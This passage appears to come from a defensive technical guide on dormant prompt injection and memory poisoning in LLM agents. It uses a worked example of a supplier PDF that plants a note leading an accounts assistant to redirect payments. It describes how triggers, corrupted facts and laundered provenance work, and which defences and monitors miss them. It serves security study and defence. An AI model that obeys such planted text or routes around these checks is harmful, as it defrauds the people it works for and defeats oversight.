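The tester can reduce the number of runs by assuming that a trigger has only one part. Every run needs a date, a phrase and a role anyway, so 365 settings can cover every date while rotating through the phrases and roles. At eight runs per setting, that makes 2,920 runs. Covering every pair of values, such as each phrase on each date, takes 7,300 settings and 58,400 runs. Both methods take far fewer runs than testing every combination, but they would probably miss a trigger that combines all three conditions.

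Dates are the easiest part to cut down. One run set far in the future can cover every instruction that applies from a certain day onwards, but an instruction for one exact day needs a run on that day. Moser and colleagues criticise an earlier method for setting the system clock to different values, which could miss the exact time the malware expected. For the supplier's PDF, a reasonable list would include the dates in the document, the dates of the next few payment runs and one date several years ahead.

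A shorter list leaves more triggers untested. If the list contains the correct trigger with probability $c$, the chance of catching the instruction is

$c\,[1-(1-q)^n]$

With $c = 0.6$, $q = 0.342$ and eight runs, this is 58%. A thousand runs would raise it only to 60%, so trying more triggers would be a better use of the tester's time.

### Masked re-execution

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that checks an agent while it works. The method is based on the observation that an agent controlled by an injected instruction no longer depends much on its user's request. Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON runs the model again with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce nearly the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool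 results and not from the user, so MELON stops the agent.

Two details of MELON's comparison would also be useful in trigger simulation. MELON keeps a list of every tool call from the masked runs, because the agent may finish the user's task before turning to the injected one. It also compares only the tool calls, not the surrounding text, and for e-mails it compares the recipient but not the message. When Zhu and colleagues compared the text too, the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

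They tested MELON in AgentDojo with four kinds of immediate injection:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence (%) | With MELON (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence (%) | With MELON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 0.2 | 80.4 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini | 15.8 | 1.0 | 57.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5 | 1.3 | 74.9 | 63.9 |

The method roughly doubles the cost of model calls. On GPT-4o it also raised false alarms on 9 of 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real risks, but a department whose assistant follows a written invoice procedure might see such alarms as interruptions to normal work.

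MELON may work less well against dormant instructions, because their payloads depend on the user's message. If the planted text waits for "thanks", the original run contains the word but the masked run does not. The masked run may then produce no matching call, and MELON would let the payload through. The same could happen with a task trigger. However, the neutral prompt tells the model to carry out instructions, and some models might obey the planted one without waiting for its condition. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

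The paper's guarantee doesn't settle the question. It covers a version that averages the results of $n$ different neutral prompts and raises an alarm if the average similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If successful attacks have an expected similarity $\mu_V$ above the threshold, the probability of a miss is at most

$\exp\left(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\right)$

so more prompts make a miss less likely. But if a missing trigger pushes $\mu_V$ below $\theta$, the condition fails, and averaging over more prompts makes a miss more likely. The bound also requires the prompts to give independent results, which is doubtful when the same model answers all of them.

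MELON would probably miss a corrupted fact too. The employee asked for the payment, so the masked run, without that request, would be unlikely to make it. MELON also misses attacks that work through the assistant's reply, such as advice to buy something expensive, because it monitors only tool calls. These attacks made up 48 of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

In trigger simulation, the tester instead keeps the user's message, replaces the document and looks for calls that differ between the runs. This can reveal payloads that depend on both the document and the message, provided the tester has chosen the right message.

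The evidence that trigger simulation works is indirect. When Szczepaniak and colleagues or Li and colleagues planted text and then supplied its trigger, they were in effect running the simulation with a trigger they already knew. Their results show that a correct trigger often exposes a dormant instruction, but not how often a tester would think of that trigger or how many harmless documents would cause suspicious differences. There is no recall or false-positive rate for the method from either the defence comparison by Szczepaniak and colleagues, which did not include trigger simulation, or the MELON experiments, which did not include dormant instructions.

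### Which documents justify the cost

A modest plan for testing one document might use 12 settings, with eight runs on the document and eight on its clean copy in each setting, or 192 runs in all. If a run costs 5 cents, testing 100,000 documents would cost $960,000, which is hard to justify for ordinary e-mail.

The cost is reasonable for documents that a scanner and a second reader have already flagged. In the earlier example with thresholds by length, both flagged about 102 of 100,000 documents, and roughly 8 of those contained planted text. Testing all 102 would take about 19,600 runs and cost around $980. It would also give the reviewer logs, which are more useful than a score because a log that shows the assistant changing bank details after an approval leaves little doubt about what the document does.

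A test that triggers nothing is much weaker evidence. With the 58% chance of detection calculated above and no false alarms, the share of planted documents would fall from about 8% before testing to 3.6% among those that passed. If a reviewer released the documents that passed, about one in every 28 would still be planted.

Shared skills, rule files and descriptions of new tools are worth testing by simulation even if no scanner has flagged them, because they have a wide reach and a company adds few of them compared with the e-mails it receives. Their purpose also narrows the list of triggers, since a skill for processing invoices will mostly be used when someone processes an invoice. The company should repeat the test when the file changes or the assistant switches to another model.

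Simulation makes sense for the supplier's PDF if a scanner flags it or staff plan to add it to the shared index. If the simulation triggers nothing but the flagged passage still has no innocent explanation, an employee can copy the prices into a new table and keep the original away from the assistant.

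## Guarding memory writes and later actions

If the scanner passes the supplier's PDF and nobody tests the file by simulation, the software can still stop the attack at two points. It can check the note before the assistant saves it and, nine days later, check the change of bank details before the assistant makes it.

| | Write check | Action check |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The proposed note or skill edit, ideally with its source | The tool call and its arguments, ideally with the origin of the text behind them |
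| What it can block | Planted text on its way into memory or a skill file | A harmful call, wherever the planted text was waiting |
| What it misses | Text that waits in the conversation history | Harm done through the assistant's written answer |
| Cost in ordinary use | The assistant fails to save useful notes | The assistant refuses or delays legitimate work |

Blocking a memory write can prevent more attacks than the success rate of a single attempt suggests, because a saved instruction that fails once can still work later. When Li and colleagues retried failed attacks in a new session, the success rate for plain dormant instructions saved in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory rose from 41.0% to 85.6%.

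### Four routes into memory

A write check has to cover every way an agent can save text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four. Outside text can tell the agent to save something. The system prompt can contain a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. When a conversation ends or grows too long, the software may have the model condense it into a memory (compaction). The agent may also turn a finished task into a skill.

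Planted text has to look like an instruction only when it contains a request to save something. Otherwise, the model decides what to keep, so the text can pass as an ordinary fact or a useful step. Dash and colleagues note that compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and that the model may treat a repeated claim as important. Agents that revise their own skills face a further risk because they count every error-free run as confirmation that a skill works, so later revisions can build on a planted step.

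Attacks through these routes succeeded about half the time on average against two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. A check on only the assistant's memory tool could miss text that enters through compaction or a new skill.

### Telling the assistant what not to save

The cheapest write check is an instruction to the assistant itself. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions:

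- Naive hardening adds orders to the system prompt not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- Optimised hardening uses GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, to refine those orders against attacks.
- Marking wraps outside content in tags and adds a strict reminder not to form memories from tagged text.
- The combined version uses naive hardening and marking together.

They tested each defence against their original attack and an adaptive one, which they made by rerunning the same automated search with access to the defended prompt format. The table shows the percentage of false conversational memories that each model saved, with the original attack first in each pair and the adaptive attack second.

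| Model | No defence | Naive hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
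| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

Optimised hardening stopped nearly all attempts at the original attack, but the adaptive attack raised the rate on Kimi-K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%, and on DeepSeek V4-Pro from 0.4% to 25.2% (the paper's text gives 21.8%). Sonnet and Gemini stayed at zero. For memories about agent actions, the rate on Kimi rose from 2.5% to 37.5%.

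The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the original, because an automated search doesn't always find something better. An attacker can use whichever works, so the higher number in each pair is the fairer measure. By that measure, each defence let through at least 64.6% of the false memories on at least one model. But for every model except DeepSeek, one of the four defences kept the rate at 3.4% or lower. A company should test several defences on its own model instead of adopting the one with the best average. It should also expect a determined attacker to do better than one automated search.

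Neither kind of hardening stopped the models from saving what users directly asked them to save, but this doesn't show whether they would still save other useful information. An accounts assistant that refuses to save anything from outside content might fail to note a supplier's delivery days, which the department would want it to keep.

These tests covered assistants that save their own memories. If a separate program decides what to keep, an instruction to the assistant doesn't control that program, so the program needs its own check.

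### Scoring each proposed memory

Torres and colleagues put a language model between the agent and its memory. Their system, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, the model only decides whether a proposed memory would be useful. At the middle level, it gives the memory four scores from 0 to 1, for origin $o$, trust $r$, type $t$ and utility $u$. Ordinary code then calculates usefulness and vulnerability:

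$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1-o)$

The code admits the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender.

In the supplier example, the code rejects an instruction from an untrusted sender because its $V$ is 0.8. If the model gives the supplier the same origin score as a client, $V$ is 0.5 and the instruction passes. A false account number that the model classes as a fact gets $V = 0$ whoever sent it, so it passes this test. It also passes the usefulness test if the model considers it essential, even with a trust score of 0. The middle level is therefore a poor defence against corrupted facts.

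At the strictest level, a model scores the memory on a seven-point checklist. One point is whether the memory could do harm, for example by redirecting messages, and a low score on it means immediate rejection. If the memory passes the checklist, a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. A legitimate change of bank might also fail this test, so the department would need another way to record one.

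Without a defence, agents saved about 98% of the planted memories. With AM-Sentry at its strictest level, they saved an average of 15% when GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini-2.5-Flash was the judge, but 77% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval and drop those that contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Combining this screen with the strictest level reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour from about 60% to under 12% with the first three judges, and to 20% with Llama.

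As with document scanners, the question given to the judging model affects what it catches. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the attacks phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. The AM-Sentry results above are for the politely phrased attacks.

To measure the defence's effect on ordinary work, Torres and colleagues gave the agents an invented working week in which deadlines and contact details changed. With a memory system called A-Mem, the strictest level or the retrieval screen lowered three of the four models' scores for matching the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. The loss is small, but an invented week may not contain the awkward cases of a real office. Each save at the strictest level can also need two extra model calls. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by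 intuition and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence, so the 12% could rise as the Kimi result did.

They also consider A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that looks for consensus among retrieved memories and treats outliers as suspicious. They argue that it doesn't suit memories of facts, because these don't contain lines of reasoning to compare. If the accounts assistant has only one note about a supplier's bank, there is nothing to compare it with.

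### Monitoring tool results and writes together

Li and colleagues compared three defences on 450 cases per model. The cases covered dormant instructions and corrupted facts equally across conversation history, memory and skills. The rule defence added instructions about reliability to the agent's prompt. The guard defence checked tool results with Llama Guard. The runtime defence used a small monitoring model, AgentDoG1.5-4B, to check tool results and to block unsafe updates to memory and skills before they took effect.

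| Attacks that succeed with | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen3.5-Plus (%) | Qwen3.5-Flash (%) | All four models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.4 | 33.3 | 36.9 | 14.7 | 31.8 |
| Rule defence | 18.0 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Guard defence | 22.0 | 16.9 | 30.7 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Runtime defence | 16.9 | 15.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

The runtime defence had the lowest overall attack success rate, but about half of the attacks that worked without a defence still worked with it. The write check may not account for all of its advantage over the guard defence, because the two also used different models to read tool results. In a third of the cases, the text stayed in the conversation history, so there was no memory or skill update to block. On Qwen3.5-Flash, the guard defence did slightly better than the runtime defence, but the difference was seven cases out of 450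 and could be due to chance.

The added instructions reduced attacks on DeepSeek-R1 by more than half but hardly affected either Qwen model. As with hardening and marking, the result on one model does not reliably predict the result on another. These figures also cover only attacks, so a buyer would need to measure separately how many legitimate notes the monitor blocks.

### What model training leaves open

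Planted text in the conversation history never goes through a write check, so the model itself has to resist it. SecAlign trains a model to do this using pairs of answers, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys an instruction planted in outside data, and makes the first kind more likely. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested the released version, Meta-SecAlign-70B, against the Llama-3.3-70B model it is based on.

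| Model | Immediate instructions (%) | Dormant, fired on first reading (%) | Dormant, fired on the trigger turn (%) | Dormant, either turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 27.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

After training, no attack succeeded on the first reading, when the planted text arrived as a tool result and the model had learned to treat instructions there as data. On the trigger turn, the planted instruction was already in the conversation history, and the only new text was the user's harmless message. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that training on single turns doesn't cover this situation. Their explanation fits when the failures occurred, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A direct test would compare runs in which the old tool result is still marked as untrusted with runs in which it isn't.

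The 11.8% covers all 2,002 pairs, so it should be compared with the 27.5% in the same table. By that comparison, SecAlign prevented 57% of the dormant attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Using the 34.3% baseline used for the document scanners, which covers only 1,556 of the dormant runs, would overstate this as 66%.

The researchers then trained the model further on 1,200 pairs of answers that covered both turns. The best version, after 50 training steps, still carried out 9.6% of the dormant instructions. After 150 steps the rate was 10.4%, so further training didn't help. SecAlign adds no delay when the assistant runs, but only someone who can change the model's weights can use it. The accounts department rents its model, so it would depend on the vendor to apply SecAlign.

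### Labels that stay with the text

An action check can track where text came from instead of judging its wording. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, labels data and applies the same label to anything the program derives from it. For an agent, the software labels outside text as untrusted and refuses sensitive tool calls that the text could have influenced.

*FIDES*, a system from 2025, does this while an agent plans its tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that it labels data for confidentiality and for integrity, or whether the data is trustworthy. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases these labels when a planning run ends. A dormant instruction that reaches memory can therefore outlast them. MemLineage's own system attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives into later sessions. A company could use both systems,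 with FIDES checking tool calls within a run.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) sets out a simple rule of this kind for an e-mail assistant. Let $T = 1$ if the current session is untrusted and $\ell(m) = 1$ if memory entry $m$ carries the untrusted label. A session starts with $T = 0$, and the software then applies three steps:

- It sets $T = 1$ when the agent reads outside text or retrieves an entry with $\ell(m) = 1$, and leaves it there for the rest of the session.
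- When the agent saves a new entry, it sets $\ell(m) = T$.
- It allows a sensitive tool call only if $T = 0$.

The table shows what happens to the supplier's PDF under this rule and two weaker ones. Delayed tool invocation bypassed the per-turn rule in Gemini.

| Event | Block for one turn | Label erased after each run | Label kept with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the PDF | Sensitive tools are unavailable this turn | The run becomes untrusted | The session becomes untrusted |
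| It saves a note | The note has no label | The label disappears when the run ends | The note carries the label |
| Nine days later, an employee approves an invoice | No outside text arrives, so there is no block | The new run starts as trusted | The new session starts as trusted |
| The assistant retrieves the note | It counts as the assistant's own text | It counts as the assistant's own text | The session becomes untrusted |
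| It tries to change the bank details | The call goes through | The call goes through | The software refuses the call |

A system that erases its labels could still stop this attack by treating everything from memory as untrusted, but that would include the department's own notes. The persistent label also works when the trigger is a "thanks" in the original chat, because the session is still untrusted on the next turn.

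*Trojan Hippo Bench* includes a proof that no series of hostile e-mails can cause a successful call to a sensitive tool in a session that has retrieved labelled memory. This holds however the attack is worded, because the rule doesn't depend on wording. But the guarantee covers only the tools on the sensitive list, which in the benchmark are those that send data out of the system. A tool that changes a supplier's bank details sends nothing out, so the accounts department would have to add it to the list, along with any tool that makes payments.

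### How a label gets lost

Trust labels fail if the software drops them when text passes through a trusted tool. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that gives less weight to information from less trusted sources. The attacker sent false information through a tool the agent trusted. The attack succeeded every time when the information took on the tool's trust level, and never when it kept the low trust level of its original source. The tests were synthetic, and the paper leaves to future work the building of a tracker that follows information through every trusted tool.

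In the supplier example, the assistant's summary acts as the trusted tool. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that summarising can remove the visible signs of an injection, so a filter on the finished memory may find nothing suspicious. The supplier database poses a similar risk, since a false account number could look like an official record once the assistant has entered it there.

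*From Agent Traces to Trust* describes NeuroTaint, which tries to follow influence through rewording and reuse in memory instead of relying on copied words. *MemLineage* argues that NeuroTaint does nothing to protect its labels against tampering. Cryptography can provide that protection, but proof that nobody altered a label or an entry doesn't show that the entry is harmless.

### What labels cost

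The simplest way to avoid losing a label is to treat everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that this could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Under the rule in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, an assistant that has read the inbox can't send an e-mail in the same session, even to reply to a message it read.

A persistent label makes the problem worse over time. Suppose that 30% of the notes in the accounts department's memory carry the label and that each invoice approval retrieves five notes at random. The chance that all five are free of the label is

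$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$

so the software would refuse sensitive calls in about 83% of approvals. Any notes saved in those sessions would also carry the label, which would raise the 30%. In practice the share could be higher from the start, because most of what the assistant knows about a supplier comes from that supplier's documents.

A finer rule would label individual values instead of the whole session. The software could then let the assistant approve an invoice but refuse to enter an account number that came from the PDF. This would stop the attack in the example and also catch a corrupted fact. It would miss an instruction to delete the supplier's record, because the supplier's name comes from the employee's request and the PDF influences only the decision to delete.

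CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates data from control. In a design like this, outside text can supply information but can't choose which tools the assistant calls. A planted instruction to delete a record would then have no effect, though the system would still need rules about which values a payment may use. Szczepaniak and colleagues object that defences that look for calls outside the user's plan can miss a dormant instruction. The instruction can wait until the user requests a certain kind of call and then trigger another of the same kind, such as a second payment when the user asked for only one.

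In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, the trust limit that blocks false information from a low-trust source also blocks true corrections from that source. It would also block an update from a supplier that really has changed banks, so the department needs a way to remove a label. Finance staff could do this by checking the number and adding it to the trusted list.

### Asking the employee to confirm

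The software can ask the employee to approve a sensitive call instead of refusing it outright. The request should appear in a window that the software controls, because the 2026 attacks on Gemini showed that planted text can make a "yes" in the chat appear to answer a different question. The window should show the actual arguments of the call, not the assistant's description of them.

Asking a user to confirm an action works best when the action itself is unexpected. An employee who has only approved an invoice would have good reason to refuse a request to change the supplier's bank details. But if the AI's memory already lists a thief's account number as the supplier's, the employee sees a payment they asked for, with the correct supplier, invoice number and amount. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so many would approve it. The log would then show that an employee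 had confirmed the payment, which could make the fraud harder to recognise.

The assistant's question can also be part of the attack, as in the variant that needs a missing detail. Li and colleagues point out that supplying the detail doesn't authorise the action. Software that treats any reply from the user as consent would wrongly treat the action as authorised.

Frequent confirmations make careless approval more likely. If the department pays 40 invoices a day and confirms each one, employees will see about 800 confirmation windows in a month of 20 working days. If the software compares each account number with the trusted list and requests confirmation only when they differ, the windows should be rare, because suppliers seldom change banks. Each window can show the listed number beside the new one, with the name and date of the document that supplied the new number. The software can name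 that document only if the note records its source.

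## Searching existing stores and cleaning up after a find

A write check doesn't catch notes the assistant saved before the check was installed. If the supplier's PDF arrived in March and the accounts department installed its scanner in May, the planted note is already in memory and the PDF is still in the mailbox. The department has to search the documents and notes it already has. If it finds planted text, it has to do more than delete the passage.

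### Rescanning on a schedule and after each update

Each new version of a detector should rescan the documents that earlier versions passed. In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, retraining raised Prompt Guard 2's recall on documents from 52.7% to 87.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. Of 100 planted documents, the old version would miss about 47. The retrained version would catch about 88, at most 53 of which the old one had already caught, so a rescan would find at least 35 of the 47. The gain would probably be smaller on wording unlike the training data.

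Computing time is rarely an obstacle. At 2.9 milliseconds per 500-word document, DeFuse could rescan 100,000 documents in about five minutes. Checking the alarms takes longer, because a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms. To avoid repeating that work, the software can store a hash of each passage a reviewer has cleared and show reviewers only new or changed passages.

Rescans also need to run on a regular schedule because shared files and linked pages change between updates. They should cover memory entries, skill files and scheduled tasks as well as documents. Memory entries need their own detection threshold because they are short and the assistant has often reworded them. The original files are worth rescanning even if the memory entries look clean, because the files still contain the condition and payload together.

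### Searching the logs for writes that followed outside content

A content scan can't recognise a false account number, but the logs may show how it arrived. An analyst can search them for sessions in which the assistant read outside content and then wrote to memory or a skill file. This search works whatever the wording of the planted text. In the supplier example, the log would show that an employee asked for a summary and that the assistant opened an attachment, then saved a note about bank details that nobody had asked it to keep.

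Microsoft (2026) describes such a record in a June post on protecting AI memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot logs each memory update, and analysts can search for the MemoryUpdated field and combine the results with other security data. Microsoft presents full tracing, from the source document to the memory's later influence, as a goal, so an analyst may learn that a memory changed and still have to work out which document changed it. Microsoft's guidance on agent memory recommends logging reads and deletions too, with the time, identity and source. Analysts can use the logged reads to find which later sessions used a note.

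Searches can fail because of timing. Assistants often update memory after a conversation ends, so the analyst should match events by session rather than by timestamp. Logs may also expire before the planted text does. The hunting page in Microsoft's security product, Defender, covers the last 30 days of raw data. Amazon's Bedrock agents can keep memories for up to 365 days, according to Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*. A company should keep its logs of memory writes for at least as long as it keeps the memories.

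### Ranking entries by what they could influence

A log search may return thousands of entries, so reviewers should start with those that could affect the most harmful actions. A note with an account number could redirect a payment, so it should be read before a note about delivery days, which could at worst cause a missed delivery. Entries that apply to every task, such as a rule about whose requests need no approval, should also be read early, even if they don't mention payments.

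The subject of the source document is a poor basis for ranking entries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model from Forcepoint, a security company, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that the agent relies on in unrelated tasks weeks later. The number of times the assistant has retrieved an entry helps estimate past damage, but an entry it has never retrieved may still be triggered later.

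### Why a failed attack still needs cleaning up

Li and colleagues counted how often agents updated a store without the attack succeeding immediately. In those cases, they supplied the trigger once more in a new session. The first three columns of figures below are averages over seven models, and the last two cover only the successful writes by Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Attack and store | Runs with a write (%) | Attack succeeded (%) | Write without success (%) | Qwen3.5-Plus, first trigger (%) | Qwen3.5-Plus, after one more (%) |
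|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dormant instruction, memory | 84.1 | 32.4 | 51.8 | 41.0 | 85.6 |
| Plain dormant instruction, skills | 81.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| Missing detail, memory | 72.6 | 31.5 | 41.7 | 29.1 | 41.1 |
| Missing detail, skills | 73.6 | 39.0 | 34.7 | 57.2 | 61.4 |
| Corrupted fact, memory | 70.3 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 60.7 | 94.3 |
| Corrupted fact, skills | 65.6 | 58.8 | 6.9 | 91.7 | 93.6 |

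With plain dormant instructions and memory, 51.8% of runs ended with an update to the store but no harm. An investigator who looked only for harmful actions would miss all of these runs. The figure counts update calls, so some of the saved notes may not have contained a working instruction.

In the retry on Qwen3.5-Plus, about 76% of the failed attacks that were in its memory succeeded with one more trigger, compared with 41.0% on the first attempt. Chance alone doesn't explain the increase, because if every case had a fixed probability of firing, those that failed once would on average fire less often the second time. Something about the new session probably made the attacks easier. Perhaps the agent relied more on its memory once the earlier conversation was gone, but the experiment doesn't test this.

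Retrying helped even more with corrupted facts in the same model's memory, where about 85% of the failed attacks succeeded the second time. It helped much less with plain dormant instructions in other settings. About 2% of those that had failed in Qwen3.5-Plus's skills worked on the retry, and the success rate in Qwen3.5-Flash's memory rose from 8.5% to 18.3%. A company can't know in advance which case applies to its assistant, so it should treat any planted text that gets saved as an incident.

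### Isolating the assistant and preserving the evidence

If a log search finds the planted note about the supplier, the clean-up has six steps: isolating the agent, preserving the source and logs, tracing the copies, removing them or rolling back, rerunning the trigger, and reviewing past actions.

The department isolates the assistant by suspending its payment and supplier-editing tools, its memory writes and its scheduled tasks. The department shares one memory, so a colleague's next approval could retrieve the same note even after the chat in which someone noticed the problem is closed. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco discusses MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory that the vendor has since fixed. It showed how one poisoned memory could spread across sessions, users and subagents, which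 are helper agents that handle part of a task. Matsuoka points out that an agent without the authority to do damage can still pass the text to one that has it, so the department should isolate every agent that shares the memory, even those that can't make payments.

Questioning the live assistant about the note is also a mistake. In the accounts department, the question could bring the planted note back into context while the payment tools are available. Investigators should ask an isolated copy instead. Microsoft suggests that users ask an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is biased advice.

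Next, the department copies the PDF and its e-mail, the note with its time and source, the current skill files and the logs. It does this before anyone deletes the note, because the note contains the wording to search for and the condition to test later. The copies must be stored where the assistant can't read them. An incident report that quotes the instruction becomes a new carrier if staff save it in the shared document index.

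### Tracing copies that no longer look alike

Memory software often rewrites what it stores, so the copies may share no wording with the PDF. *MemoryDojo* (2026) notes that a memory update can also link statements or merge them with older entries. One sentence from the PDF could therefore end up in several notes.

Tracing reads and writes in the logs is more reliable than searching for particular wording. The investigator lists every session that read the PDF and every entry those sessions wrote. The investigator then adds any later session that retrieved one of those entries, along with whatever that session wrote, and repeats this step until nothing new turns up. In the supplier example, the summary session wrote the planted note. The approval session retrieved it, changed the supplier record and saved a second note saying that the details were up to date. A search for the PDF's wording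 could miss the second note, which looks like the assistant's own record of routine work.

The resulting list will include many harmless entries, because a session that retrieved the planted note may have saved something unrelated. Reviewers can use the list to decide which entries to inspect, but an entry's presence on it isn't enough reason to delete it.

Copies can also survive outside memory. A deleted file may remain in the search index until someone updates the index, and the assistant may have added a planted step to its invoice procedure. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), contamination can reappear after an apparent clean-up if traces remain in summaries, retrieval indices or copies elsewhere. The survey also cites work on plans and summaries that stay active after someone deletes the stored record, so the department should end all running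 sessions before it starts deleting.

### Removing entries or rolling back

The simplest removal method is to delete everything that came from the untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score combined the share of poisoned entries removed ($ER$), the share of useful memory kept ($UR$) and resistance to the poison's return ($RR$):

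$RC = \dfrac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$

Doing nothing gives $ER = 0$ and wiping the store gives $UR = 0$, so both score zero. Deleting by source scored highest, at 0.64, and removed four of the five classes of poisoned entry, including the dormant one.

The remaining cases were instructions embedded in legitimate memories from trusted sources. For example, a merge might have added the planted instruction to a colleague's note about delivery days. No automatic method could remove these instructions without also destroying the useful fact. The recovery tool in *memorywire* quarantines such entries for a person to review. The test was small and used the format's own source field, so a company whose notes lack reliable source records can't expect the same result.

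*MemAudit* (2026) ranks stored memories after someone has observed harmful behaviour, without needing labels on the poisoned entries. The ranking is based on each memory's estimated causal contribution to that behaviour and how unusual it looks within the memory's structure. Removing the suspicious memories substantially reduced attack success in its tests. But an instruction that has never fired has produced no harmful behaviour to analyse, so the department would first have to trigger it in an isolated copy. *memorywire* concludes that source records and rollback work better for recovery than looking for anomalous content. If the records exist, it makes sense to use them first, then use a ranking like MemAudit's to look for what they miss.

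*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gentler approach called DREAM, which uses weak probes to expose poisoned memories and then suppresses them while preserving the others. Suppressing a memory's influence may leave its text in the store, so a department using such a system would still need to check for it. The same check is needed after telling the assistant to forget the note, since its reply that it has done so isn't proof.

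Rolling back means restoring the memory from a backup, and the likely mistake is choosing one that is too recent. If the fraud is discovered on the day of the approval, restoring the previous day's backup brings back the planted note, which by then is more than a week old. The backup has to be from before the day the PDF arrived, and staff then have to check and restore the useful notes saved since. Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback may fail if the agent's credentials also let it change the backups.

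Neither method corrects the supplier database, where the assistant changed the bank details. Finance staff have to restore the details from the trusted list. They also have to remove the PDF from the mailbox, or the assistant could save the note again the next time someone asks for a summary.

### Rerunning the trigger and reviewing past actions

To test the clean-up, the department approves an invoice in an isolated copy of the cleaned assistant and checks whether the copy tries to change the bank details. The result means little unless the same test triggers the instruction in a copy made before the clean-up. If the instruction fired in 12 of 20 runs before and in none of 20 afterwards, the removal probably worked for that trigger. If it fired in only one of 20 before, it would have about a 36% chance of not firing in 20 further runs even if nobody had removed it.

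The runs should start in new sessions because the results for Qwen3.5-Plus suggest that a test in an old chat could understate the risk. A third copy that never received the PDF would show how the assistant normally behaves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a benchmark with a similar control, comparing agents that saw information before its deletion with agents that never saw it.

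The final step is to review everything the assistant did between the PDF's arrival and its isolation, particularly in sessions that retrieved a traced entry. Staff should compare every account the assistant paid with the trusted list and contact the bank about any that don't match. A review that stops at the approval where the fraud came to light could miss earlier payments, as well as payments that employees made without the assistant from the altered supplier record.

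A lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attack succeeded, because an employee can get exactly the help they asked for in the same run as a successful attack. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash completed the user's requests in 65.2% of runs, even though attacks succeeded in 55.6%.

### What companies have found in ordinary use

People often cite three reports as evidence that planted text is already a practical problem. Microsoft published one, on planted recommendations, in February 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the other two, an article on agent memory in October 2025 and *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026.

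| Report | How the cases arose | Count | Was the text dormant? | Did it show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 | Review of AI-related links in e-mail over 60 days | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Saved at once, meant to affect later answers | No |
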